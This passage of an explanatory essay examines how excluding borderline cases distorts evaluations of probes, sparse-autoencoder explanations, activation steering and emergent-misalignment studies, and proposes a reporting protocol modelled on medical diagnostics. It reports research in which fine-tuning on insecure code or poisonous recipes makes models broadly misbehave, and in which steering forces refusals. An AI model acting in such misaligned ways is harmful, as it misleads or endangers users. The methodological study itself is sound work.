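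Correlation between the labels and the unit's activations was one of the five. When the researchers sampled inputs at random and added wrong labels, it fell for 99.9% of units. When they took half of the sample from the strongest activations and half at random, as in much earlier work, correlation fell for only 60.3% of units and AUROC for 59.2%. For units whose correct description was known, the researchers also measured how consistently each method scored correct descriptions above wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation got 0.88 with random sampling and 0.66 with the mixed sample.

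A more direct remedy is to test explanations on texts that don't activate the latent but resemble those that do. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds as many as 50 texts that activate a similar latent but not the one being explained. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) drops the written explanation and asks which of several texts activates a different latent from the rest. The latent clearly doesn't fire on these added or odd texts, so they are hard examples rather than ambiguous ones. Researchers can use them to check whether an explanation is too broad, and use weakly activating texts to check whether it is too narrow.

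The choice of texts affects the scores of individual latents more than the average score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of text collection, sample, explaining model and wording together caused more variation in explanation scores than the design of the autoencoder did. Average detection scores for one model stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But when the researchers drew new examples from the same collection, the ten latents with the best detection scores overlapped with the previous ten only about as much as chance would predict. Their detection test compares the strongest activations with random inactive text, and they didn't test whether sampling the full range of activations would make the ranking more stable. With this test, a high score from a single draw is little reason to prefer one latent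 over another.

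## Steering experiments and causal claims

A probe or a latent can track a property that has no influence on what the model does. Steering tests for influence directly by pushing the model's activations along a direction while the prompt stays the same. If the output changes, the push caused the change, at least for the prompts, strengths and outcome that the researchers tested. For instance, testing a truth direction on sentences about cities doesn't show how steering along it would affect the model's output on contested claims.

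Successful steering also doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built directions for 36 behaviours, using seven types of training prompt for each. Directions for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. They steered about equally well, so successful steering doesn't show which one the model itself uses. Failed steering doesn't prove that a concept is absent, either. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found concepts that were present in a model's activations even though steering had no effect on them.

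Researchers can drop borderline cases from a steering experiment when they choose the examples that define the direction, the prompts they test it on, or the outputs they count.

### The examples that define the direction

Most steering directions are differences of means, so dropping borderline examples can tilt them towards the wording of the clear ones, just as it can tilt a difference-of-means probe and make some of its scores wrong. Steering with a tilted direction changes the style of the output along with the intended property, and a judge may mistake the change in style for a change in the property. For example, if all the clear high-stakes messages were formal, steering towards high stakes might make a chatbot more formal, which a judge could read as caution.

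Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along the steering direction. This finding compares different behaviours, so it doesn't show that removing overlapping examples from one behaviour's dataset would make steering more reliable. Removing them would make the dataset for a behaviour that is hard to steer look like the dataset for an easy one, without changing how the model represents the behaviour.

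### The same push on different prompts

The choice of test prompts can change the size of an effect even if steering works the same way on every prompt. Suppose a chatbot adds a warning to its answer with probability p. The log-odds, z = log(p/(1 − p)), are 0 when p is 50%, and the formula

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

turns them back into a probability. Now suppose that steering adds a fixed amount to z. The table shows what happens to three prompts when that amount is 1 and when it is 6.

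| Starting z | Starting probability | After adding 1 | After adding 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 5% (up 3 points) | 88% (up 86 points) |
| 0 | 50% | 73% (up 23 points) | Almost 100% (up 50 points) |
| 4 | 98% | 99% (up 1 point) | Almost 100% (up 2 points) |

If the prompts are split equally among the three kinds, adding 1 to z raises the probability by 9 points on average. A study that drops the undecided prompts (z = 0) would report only 2 points, so here the exclusion hides most of the effect.

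Dropping ambiguous prompts can also exaggerate an effect. Many steering tests use only prompts on which the model rarely shows the behaviour, since those leave the most room for change. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, for instance, adds its directions only to prompts whose correct answer is not the target. Suppose that half of the relevant prompts start at z = −4 and half at z = 0. Adding 6 to z raises the probability of the behaviour by 68 percentage points on average, but a test on only the prompts that start at −4 gives 86. The average is lower because a prompt that starts at 50% can rise by at most 50 points.

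Dropping the undecided prompts can also change the sign of the measured effect if steering affects them differently. If steering adds 1 to z on the clear prompts but subtracts 1 on the undecided third, the probability falls by 6 points on average across all prompts but rises by 2 points on the clear prompts alone.

Some evidence supports the assumption of a fixed shift. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say things typical of a persona, such as a psychopath. As they increased the steering strength, the average probability of a matching answer followed the S-shaped curve the formula predicts. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar rule for a simplified model, in which steering multiplies the probability of each next word by an exponential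 factor. But Bigelow and colleagues found that the curve held only within a limited range of strengths, and their formula fits averages better than raw data. Individual prompts may therefore respond quite differently.

Some studies measure the change in log-odds instead of the change in probability. This removes the ceiling at 100%, but it treats a shift from −4 to −3 as equal to a shift from 0 to 1, although the first hardly ever changes what the model writes. Steering can therefore have a large average effect on log-odds while changing very few answers.

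### Prompts that move the wrong way

Braun and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour being steered. For honesty, a question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the matching answer. For each of 500 test questions per behaviour, they compared the model's preference for the matching answer with and without steering.

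The average effect was positive for all seven types of training prompt. But on about a third of the questions, steering made the matching answer less likely relative to the other one. This share ranged from 3% for one behaviour to 50% for another, which is what one would expect from a direction unrelated to the behaviour. The six behaviours that were easiest to steer had a smaller share than average. Braun (2026) suggests in a longer account of this work, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

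A question counts as moving the wrong way even if the model's preference falls only slightly and its answer stays the same, so these figures don't mean that a third of the answers got worse. Braun and colleagues group their results by behaviour, not by how undecided the model was before steering, so it is unclear whether undecided prompts are the ones that tend to move the wrong way. If most of the prompts that move the wrong way are undecided ones, a test on clear prompts would miss much of the problem.

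Other work also finds prompts on which steering does not have the intended effect. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of the prompts. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) tested the standard difference-of-means method on three newer models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 test prompts for each of four tasks. They report that the average effect had the wrong sign on sycophancy in all three models, on refusal in two and on toxicity in one.

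The evidence for these reversals is weaker than it appears. Azizi and colleagues measure the probability of a target first word, such as "Actually" for correcting a misconception, minus the probability of an opposite word. A negative value could therefore mean that steering backfired or that the model already gave the opposite word a higher probability. Random directions gave negative values on 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions, but if the measure captured only the change caused by steering, that share would probably be closer to 50%. The three average reversals they quote are also small, between −0.006 and −0.028 on a scale from −1 to 1.

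A common summary figure hides this variation. As *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes, researchers average the model's preference over all test prompts at each steering strength, fit a line to the averages, and report its slope. Two prompts with slopes of 2 and −1 give an average slope of 0.5, the same as two prompts that each have a slope of 0.5.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) fits a separate line for each prompt. Each line is fitted to 20 judged answers, four at each of five steering strengths. The six sets of test prompts range from ambiguous requests to borderline harmful ones, because some side effects can appear only on certain prompts. A researcher could use the separate lines to check whether steering affects answers to ambiguous prompts differently from answers to the rest.

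### Making a model refuse to answer

Ferrando and colleagues tested steering with the latents they had found by comparing clearly known names with clearly unknown ones. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown names and counted how often it declined to answer for lack of information. Without steering, the model refused some of them. Adding the direction of the "unknown" latent made it refuse almost all of them, whether the name belonged to a player, film, city or song. Adding the "known" latent slightly reduced refusals.

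Two further comparisons strengthen the result. The researchers also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength, to check whether any push of that size would have the same effect. They then altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the model's ordinary refusals about unknown names depend on that direction, which the researchers could not have shown by only adding it. The latents also came from the base model, before the training that taught the chat model to refuse, so the search could not have picked them for their link to refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

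The test didn't include partly known names, because the labelling rule had already discarded them. Steering at the same strength would probably make the model refuse questions about those names too. The researchers used a validation set to choose the strength, which made the steering vector about twice as long as the activation. In one of their examples, steering made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Like adding 6 to z, steering that strongly could raise the probability of refusal close to 100% for almost any prompt, whatever the probability was before.

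Steering the latent slightly on partly known names would be more informative. If these are the names on which the model is most evenly balanced between answering and refusing, small changes in the latent should matter most there. If the model can name a player's team but not his birthplace, a useful latent would make it decline the question about the birthplace and still answer the one about the team. A latent that only reflects how familiar the name is would shift the responses to both questions in the same direction. The published test can't distinguish these possibilities, because it used only unknown names. It also detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, so an answer that gave the team and then apologised for not knowing the birthplace might have counted as a refusal.

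### Counting only coherent answers

Strong steering can damage the text a model generates. When *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* raised the strength to 8, the output shifted for almost every prompt, but the completions were often incoherent or off-topic. Gibberish is hard to score for honesty or caution, so a researcher might remove it before counting the results.

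Suppose 60 of 100 steered answers are coherent and 45 of those show the behaviour. If the incoherent answers are excluded, the behaviour appears in 75% of the answers, compared with 45% of all 100. Both figures are correct, but a company that wants to use the method needs the second one, because its users would also receive the 40 incoherent answers.

The filter can also create an effect where there is none. Suppose that, without steering, all 100 answers are coherent and 50 show the behaviour. Steering then garbles 35 of the answers that lack the behaviour and 5 of those that have it, and leaves the rest as they were. Of the 60 answers that are still coherent, 45 show the behaviour. The reported rate rises from 50% to 75%, although steering hasn't produced the behaviour in any answer that lacked it. This can happen because steering affects which answers are coherent, so the filter removes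 different kinds of prompts from the steered and unsteered groups.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) includes failures by sorting outcomes into under-steered, successful and over-steered, and trains a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations early in the answer. The classifier correctly identified at least 87% of the over-steered cases but misclassified 20% to 37% of the successes as under-steered. The paper attributes these errors to borderline cases, in which the steering was only just strong enough. If the test had included only obvious successes and obvious failures, the classifier would probably have looked much more accurate.

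### Exclusions in studies of emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of these experiments involve training the model rather than steering it, but the same problem arises when researchers decide which outputs to count.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, asked GPT-4o to rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and, separately, for coherence. They dropped answers with a coherence score of 50 or less. For a variant that presents each question as a template to fill in, they raised the cut-off to 99, keeping only answers with a perfect score. The results for that variant and for ordinary questions therefore come from answers that passed different filters. They also dropped answers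 without a numeric alignment score, including clear refusals. They counted any remaining answer with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned.

Another filter applied to the models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. For these models, the researchers excluded answers that gave a recipe when the question hadn't directly asked for one. This makes sense for testing whether misbehaviour spreads beyond recipes. But a poisonous recipe is harmful to whoever follows it, so the resulting rate isn't the share of answers that could hurt a user.

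The filters may have removed many answers to some questions. After training on data in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 1.4% of the time when asked to choose historical figures for a seafood dinner party. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question. If the 1.4% comes from a single model, it corresponds to one misaligned answer in about 70, so the filters would have removed about 30 of the 100 answers.

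Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, used similar ratings and the same alignment cut-off but counted refusals as fully aligned. If 100 coherent answers include 12 misaligned ones and 20 refusals, counting the refusals as aligned gives a misalignment rate of 12%, while dropping them gives 12 out of 80, or 15%. The choice made little difference in Africa and Mani's check of their cut-off, where only about 1.2% of the answers were refusals. It could matter a lot for an intervention that makes a model refuse more often.

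### An effect that grows with the cut-off

Africa and Mani studied consistency training, which teaches a model to respond similarly across related prompts or repeated samples, usually with its own outputs as examples. Unlike steering, it changes the model's weights. To test its effect on emergent misalignment, they first made models misaligned by training them on risky financial advice, then applied consistency training and compared the misalignment rate before and after.

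To check whether the result depended on the cut-off of 30, they recalculated it at five cut-offs, using about 500,000 rated answers from 75 training runs and 20 baselines. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below the cut-off, so more borderline answers count as misaligned when the cut-off is higher.

| Alignment cut-off | Mean change in misalignment rate | Runs in which the rate fell |
|---|---|---|
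| 20 | −1.6 points | 98.7% |
| 25 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 30 | −4.3 points | 97.3% |
| 35 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |
| 40 | −6.7 points | 96.0% |

The direction of the effect hardly depends on the cut-off, but its size grows about fourfold as the cut-off rises. Of the 6.7 points at the highest cut-off, 5.1 come from answers that scored between 20 and 39. A small change in the cut-off makes either no difference or a large one, probably because the judge mostly gave round scores such as 20 and 30. The results at cut-offs of 25 and 30 are identical, as are those at 35 and 40.

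Africa and Mani conclude that the training disproportionately removes borderline answers and leaves severe misalignment relatively intact. The borderline answers did change most in absolute terms, but if there were more of them to begin with, the training could have removed the same proportion of severe answers. Deciding between these explanations requires the misalignment rate before training at each cut-off, not just the change.

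Dropping the borderline answers would have hidden most of the effect. Before consistency training, an average of about 18% of answers scored below 30. If the researchers had treated scores from 20 to 39 as ambiguous and counted only answers below 20 as misaligned, the fall would have been two to three points instead of 6.7, according to a rough calculation from that starting point.

Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the first round of training had failed to produce misalignment, since these gave no baseline for measuring a change. The result therefore applies to models that already misbehave, and it doesn't show what consistency training does to a model that is only slightly misaligned. The check on cut-offs may also make the effect look more regular than it is. In the main analysis of 160 runs with this kind of misalignment, the rate fell in only 72% of them.

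## How to evaluate a probe with the borderline cases included

A company that wants to know how its high-stakes probe will do in use can test it on conversations like the one about the phone contract as well as on clear ones. The following protocol does this in nine steps:

1. State which inputs the claim is about, and sample from them.
2. Count the examples that each exclusion rule removes.
3. Ask several people to grade the examples, and let them answer "can't tell".
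4. Run the probe on every example, including the excluded ones.
5. Report clear and borderline cases separately, then weight them to their real frequency.
6. Repeat the analysis with other cut-offs.
7. Report the share of middle cases that the probe flags at the chosen threshold.
8. Test whether the probe's scores rank examples within a class.
9. Let the probe abstain, and plot its error rate against the share of cases it answers.

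Most of this needs only compute and a few more rows in a table. The grading needs people, and it is the expensive part.

### Sampling the population and counting what leaves

If the claim is about every conversation the chatbot has, the test set should start as a random sample of those conversations, so that clear and borderline cases appear in their real proportions. But if only one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one. The company could add high-stakes conversations from user complaints, but people mostly complain about obvious cases, so borderline ones would still be scarce. A better method is to have a judge rate a much larger sample, then draw a known fraction of the conversations at each score. None of these methods protects against a change in what users ask about next year.

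Evaluators should report how many examples each rule excludes. Suppose a judge rates 1,000 conversations. A score rule excludes the 240 that scored from 4 to 7, and a confidence rule excludes the 100 that the judge rated with low confidence. The two groups share 40 conversations. If the score rule is applied first, it removes 240 conversations and the confidence rule removes 60 more. In the other order, the confidence rule removes 100 and the score rule removes 200. Either way 700 remain, but a reader needs to know the order and the overlap to understand what each rule did.

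*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) gives such a count for a system in which a language model reads the documents on a case and picks the reason for the case's outcome. Of 991 labelled cases with documents, 162 passed the filter, and 33 of those formed the evaluation set. The paper also states that the filter removed every case whose correct label was "not determinable". Readers can therefore see that the results describe 16% of the cases, and which kind of case is missing. The total alone doesn't show how many of the 829 removed cases were undeterminable and how many were removed for other reasons.

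### What a count alone can establish

Counting doesn't correct the reported AUROC, but it limits how far off the figure can be. Suppose that a share q of each class is borderline. A randomly chosen positive is clear with probability 1 − q, and so is a randomly chosen negative. Both are therefore clear in (1 − q)² of all pairs. The positive is clear and the negative borderline in q(1 − q) of them, the reverse holds in another q(1 − q), and both are borderline in q². Write A(clear, borderline) for the share of pairs with a clear positive and a borderline negative that the probe ranks correctly, and likewise for the others. Then

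AUROC = (1 − q)²·A(clear, clear) + q(1 − q)·[A(clear, borderline) + A(borderline, clear)] + q²·A(borderline, borderline)

A study that drops the borderline cases reports only A(clear, clear). Suppose it is 0.98. The other three terms could be anything from 0 to 1, which gives the following limits for the full AUROC.

| Share dropped from each class | Pairs that remain | Lowest possible | Lowest if the other pairs are at chance or better | Highest possible |
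|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 64% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| 40% | 36% | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Dropping a tenth of each class leaves a usable range. Dropping 40% leaves almost nothing, because nearly two thirds of the pairs are gone.

The probe would reach the lowest figure only if it scored every borderline negative above every positive and every borderline positive below every negative. That is unlikely for a property like stakes, but part of it does happen. Schwarz's probes gave legitimate requests about malware such high scores that they blocked most of them. A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that a probe always ranks the other pairs at least as well as chance.

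The two classes can also lose different shares of their examples. If p is the share dropped from the positives and r the share dropped from the negatives, a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of the comparisons between a positive and a negative remains. In *DisaBench*, requiring raters to agree would have removed 46% of the harmful prompt-response pairs and 21% of the safe ones. That would leave 43% of the comparisons, and a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on them could have an AUROC anywhere from 0.42 to 0.99 on the full set.

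All of this assumes that each dropped case belongs to one of the two classes. A message like "Should I take it?" belongs to neither, so the formula doesn't cover it, and results for such messages need to be reported as a separate number.

### Grading the middle

To narrow these limits, researchers need labels for the dropped cases. The company could ask five people to rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10 or answer "can't tell from the text", and keep all five answers so that disagreement isn't mistaken for moderate stakes. If at least three people answer "can't tell", the conversation goes into a separate "undetermined" category. The company should set this rule before it sees the probe's scores, since it could otherwise move cases the probe handled badly into that category.

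*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) makes a similar distinction for medical tests. It separates uninterpretable results, such as a blurred scan, from intermediate ones, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. An intermediate result still carries information about the patient, while a blurred scan is closer to a missing value, and a doctor can often repeat it. Similarly, when raters of a chatbot answer "can't tell", showing them more of the conversation may let them give a grade.

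With graded ratings, the company can choose the rating at which its alarm starts. If it chooses 6, the phone contract, rated 5, becomes a borderline negative, and a conversation rated 7 becomes a borderline positive. The company can also use the ratings as graded labels for training.

More raters make the average rating more precise, but they don't settle a real dispute about what counts as high-stakes. For deception, the undetermined category may stay large however many raters there are, because they can't determine a model's beliefs from a transcript.

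### Scoring everything, then weighting

The company should also run the probe on the excluded conversations and report the four terms of the formula separately. Suppose they are 0.98 for two clear cases, 0.90 and 0.88 for the mixed pairs, and 0.65 for two borderline cases. If 10% of each class is borderline, the AUROC is 0.96. If 40% is, the AUROC is 0.88. Another company with more ambiguous traffic can put its own value of q into the formula, which it couldn't do with a single published average.

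False positive rates combine in the same way, but the weights are simply each group's share of the negatives. If a threshold flags 1% of clear negatives and 30% of borderline ones, and a fifth of the negatives are borderline, the overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%.

*STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains a checklist for medical researchers that includes this kind of breakdown. In one of its examples, exercise tests for coronary artery disease detected 39% of patients with one diseased vessel, 58% of those with two and 77% of those with three. If the three groups were equally large, the test would detect 58% of all patients. A study that left out the mildest group would report 67.5%.

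To save effort, researchers can rate more borderline cases than a random sample would contain and then correct for this with weights. If the company rates 100 of its 700 clear conversations and 100 of its 300 others, each rated conversation stands for seven in the first group and three in the second. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise. The effective sample size, meaning the size of an equally weighted sample with about the same precision, is

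n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which here is 1,000² / (100 × 49 + 100 × 9) = 172. The company loses the equivalent of 28 of its 200 ratings, and in return has 100 borderline cases instead of about 60.

The loss can be severe when the weights are very unequal. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for emergent misalignment that uses language models as judges. To choose the judges, they had one person label 425 answers, a sample that overrepresented refusals, incoherent answers and answers on which two earlier judges had disagreed. They drew 33 answers from a group of 1,433 and 80 from a group of 73,790, so each answer drawn from the larger group represented about 20 times as many answers as one drawn from the smaller group. One judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.740 on a scale where 0 is chance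 and 1 is perfect. Weighting the answers to match their real frequencies lowered it to 0.585.

Weighting lowered agreement for all nine candidates, although it might have been expected to raise it by giving hard cases less influence. This is a reason to calculate the effect instead of guessing its direction. But with weights, the effective sample size was only about 35, from roughly 185 labelled answers, and the margins of error were two to three times as wide as without them. Domingues and colleagues therefore chose their judges by the unweighted figure, which was precise enough to separate some of the candidates. That was reasonable for choosing a judge, but the unweighted figure wouldn't be suitable for estimating how often the judge is wrong in practice.

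When an exclusion rule depends on the model, two models are tested on different examples, so researchers should also compare them on the examples kept for both. Domingues and colleagues scored only coherent answers, and fine-tuning makes some models less coherent. When they recalculated every result on the items scored both before and after fine-tuning, the new figures correlated perfectly with the old ones. However, a shared set can contain very few examples. They also excluded questions on topics covered by the fine-tuning data, and those topics differed between datasets. Only 16 of 400 questions on sycophancy, and one of 400 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, could be kept for every dataset in the comparison.

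### Moving the cut-offs

The company put the boundary between the classes at 6, defined the borderline band as 4 to 7, and picked an alarm threshold for the probe. Someone else might choose differently, so it should repeat the analysis with other reasonable values and publish all the results. Widening the band is especially informative. In the bell-curve model, the AUROC keeps rising as the study discards more of the middle. If the AUROC of a real probe hardly changes, either the discarded band contains few cases or the probe handles them well, and the company can tell which from the counts.

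Two studies of emergent and related misalignment have published such checks for judge scores. Domingues and colleagues ranked eight models by how much fine-tuning increased their misbehaviour. They repeated the ranking with 15 combinations of cut-offs, three for coherence and five for misalignment, and compared each result with the ranking under their default cut-offs. The mean rank correlation was 0.984 and the lowest was 0.976, which corresponds to one swap of neighbouring models. The top two and bottom two models never moved. The size of the increase was also fairly stable for seven models, with a standard deviation across the cut-offs of 3% to 12% of the average. The exception was a model whose increase was almost zero.

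This result is reassuring, but the ranking was easy to preserve. The models' scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, and the only swaps were among four models scoring between 0.197 and 0.236. One of the 15 combinations is also the default, so it agrees by definition.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) shows that harmless training data can have a harmful effect. For example, after training on advice to preserve research data, a model may also recommend keeping the private data of an app's users. At the usual cut-off of 70 out of 100, training on animal breeding raised the rate of misaligned answers about gender equality from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% across four models. When the researchers varied the cut-off from 50 to 90, the rates changed but still rose after training. The cut-off therefore affects how common such answers appear to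 be, but not the conclusion that training makes them more common. In Africa and Mani's sweep for consistency training, the direction of the effect also stayed the same while its size changed fourfold.

Neither study tests a probe, and a stable ranking of models doesn't imply a stable AUROC for a detector. A sweep also can't reveal mistakes that affect every cut-off, such as a judge rating all conversations about medicine two points too high. Researchers may be tempted to try several cut-offs and report the best one, so Cohen and colleagues ask them to state which cut-offs they chose in advance and which they explored afterwards.

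### How many middle cases set off the alarm

The company will have to pick one threshold, and it should report what share of the middle cases that threshold flags. In the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.6, a threshold that flags 5% of the clear low-stakes conversations flags about 45% of the clear high-stakes ones. In the middle third, it flags about 14% of the conversations just below the midpoint and 22% of those just above. Roughly a quarter of all alarms would come from this middle third, which the published test excluded.

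This share isn't an error rate, because the best value depends on how the alarms are used. A company that sends every alarm to a human reviewer might want a low share to save the reviewer's time, while one that uses alarms to add a sentence of caution to the chatbot's answer might be happy with a high one. It matters that someone chooses the value deliberately, but if the paper omits the share, whoever deploys the probe makes that choice unknowingly.

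The evaluation should also report how often the probe flags undetermined cases. If it flags 60% of the messages that nobody can classify, the company can't call those alarms false, but it will have to deal with them.

### Ranking examples within a class

A probe may separate high from low stakes without tracking how high the stakes are. Evaluators can check this by testing whether the probe scores a conversation rated 9 above one rated 7. Both count as high stakes, so a probe that only separates the two classes would score them about the same.

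Suppose that the class boundary is at the median. Half of all randomly chosen pairs then consist of a positive and a negative, and the other half come from within one class. Let C be the share of all pairs that the probe puts in the same order as their stakes, and W the corresponding share for pairs within a class. Then

C = ½·AUROC + ½·W, so W = 2C − AUROC

For the bell-curve model, a standard result gives C = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. With ρ = 0.6, C is 0.705 and the AUROC is 0.779, so W is 0.63. With ρ = 0.9, W is 0.77. Ranking within a class is harder than ranking between classes, so a W of 0.63 isn't a failure. A perfect switch, which gives one score to all positives and a lower one to all negatives, has an AUROC of 1 but a W of only 0.5. A very high AUROC with a W close to 0.5 therefore suggests that the scores may carry little information beyond "positive" or "negative".

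In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced an earlier answer in the conversation with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large. A linear probe on the last word position distinguished conversations with a planted error from clean ones with an AUROC between 0.985 and 0.994 in five test conditions. The researchers then tested, using only conversations with an error, whether the probe gave higher scores when the error led to a wrong final answer on a problem the model otherwise solved. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance.

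The detection scores would not help a company decide which conversations need intervention, though a company that saw only those figures might use the probe for that purpose. Goel and colleagues also tried three ways of intervening when the probe flagged a problem. Regenerating the earlier step broke correct answers at nearly the rate it fixed wrong ones.

The samples behind the failure figures were small. The published accuracies are consistent with about 86 problems per condition, and the models solved at most 27 of those when no error was planted. Only those solved problems could count as failures caused by the error. With 15 failures, the margin of error on an AUROC would be about ±0.16, so none of the five figures alone rules out a modest effect. A probe might also rank the planted errors well by size, from adding one to multiplying by ten, even if it can't tell which ones cause failures.

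Unreliable grades can also push W towards 0.5. If raters can't consistently tell a 9 from an 8, even a perfect probe will seem to rank those examples at random. Evaluators can correct for this by calculating W for one rater against the average of the others, and comparing the probe's W with that value instead of with 1.

### Letting the probe abstain

A probe that must label every conversation "high-stakes" or "low-stakes" will make many mistakes on those that score near its threshold. If it can abstain on them, the company can pass them to a stronger model or a person. Researchers usually show the benefit by having the probe label only the conversations that score farthest from the threshold, then plotting the share of those labels that are wrong against coverage, the share of all conversations the probe labels.

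Leaving the middle cases out of the test changes this curve greatly. The table gives error rates, computed by numerical integration, for the bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.6 and a threshold at the midpoint.

| Coverage | Errors, all cases tested | Errors, middle third left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 22% |
| 80% | 25% | 17% |
| 50% | 19% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% |

A company that can accept errors in 10% of the answers would conclude from the filtered test that the probe can handle half of the company's conversations, when it can handle only a fifth. The filtered test removes the cases where abstaining is most often right, so a company relying on it would have the probe abstain too rarely.

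Wu reports this problem for the document-reading system, which can decline to give a reason when the evidence is too weak. Wu therefore presents no curve and makes no numerical claim about abstention, but proposes running the test on the unfiltered cases and counting abstention as correct whenever the true label is "not determinable". The same rule would work for the undetermined conversations in the company's test set.

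Abstaining on middling scores helps only if the difficult cases get them, and statements about invented cities often didn't. To handle such cases, the detector needs another signal, like a probe trained on a third class. Researchers can then use conformal prediction to decide when the detector abstains.

Researchers also have to count a probe's abstentions. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* makes this point about examiners who judge whether the same gun fired two cartridges. Examiners may answer "inconclusive", and a study that ignores those answers measures accuracy only on the comparisons they felt able to decide. In this study, examiners were less likely to identify matches among the harder comparisons, from a Beretta pistol, but the difference appeared only when the researchers included the inconclusive answers. Similarly, a probe that abstains on all the hard cases could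 look equally accurate on every kind of conversation if researchers ignore its abstentions.

### Reporting rules from medicine

Medical journals have had rules for reporting excluded and indeterminate cases for years. Under the STARD checklist, which Cohen and colleagues explain, researchers should include a diagram showing how many people entered a study, how many left at each stage, and why. They should also report how severe the patients' disease was and how they handled indeterminate results, which make up as many as 40% of results for some tests. Finally, they should include a table of test results against true conditions, with counts rather than just percentages, because percentages hide arithmetic mistakes.

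STARD-AI, an updated version for AI systems, comes even closer to what probe studies need. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) present it as a minimum set of criteria in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Researchers who follow *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* report their exclusion criteria in the order they applied them, for both participants and data. They also state who labelled the data and with what experience, and whether the dataset matches the distribution expected among the intended users.

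When a test can be inconclusive, *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with three rows instead of two. Here is an invented example for a probe that abstains.

| Probe's output | High-stakes | Low-stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 10 |
| Abstains | 12 | 30 |
| No alarm | 8 | 160 |

If the company ignores the abstentions, the probe catches 80 of 88 high-stakes conversations (91%) and flags 10 of 170 low-stakes ones (6%). The radiology guide recommends a worst-case calculation called "intention to diagnose", which counts every inconclusive result as an error. The probe then catches 80% and has a false positive rate of 20%. In the best case, where every abstention counts as correct, the figures are 92% and 5%. If the true labels can also be undetermined, the table needs a third column.

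*Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a meta-analysis of heart scans, used the worst-case rule. It counted an unreadable scan as a false negative if the patient had the disease and as a false positive otherwise.

But the worst case isn't necessarily the best estimate. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* reanalysed 26 studies of such scans with a statistical model that allows for the unreadable ones. Its estimates were close to those obtained by excluding the unreadable scans, while the worst-case rule gave lower estimates. We would expect this if most scans failed for reasons that had little to do with how hard the diagnosis was, such as the patient moving. Stahlmann and colleagues also cite evidence that the worst-case rule can bias estimates substantially. Similarly, when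 evaluating a probe, deleting conversations that a server error cut short may do no harm, but a rule that deletes moderate-stakes conversations removes cases because they are hard. Reporting the full table lets readers apply whichever rule suits the reason the cases were left out.

Researchers don't always follow a checklist. *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, by Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues, found that test researchers often overlook inconclusive results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy* reviewed 114 studies published in *European Radiology* in 2015 and 2019, long after the checklist first appeared in 2003. Fewer than a fifth reported how they had handled indeterminate results. Interpretability has no such checklist in general use, so it isn't surprising that few probe studies report how many examples they dropped.

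### What the protocol costs

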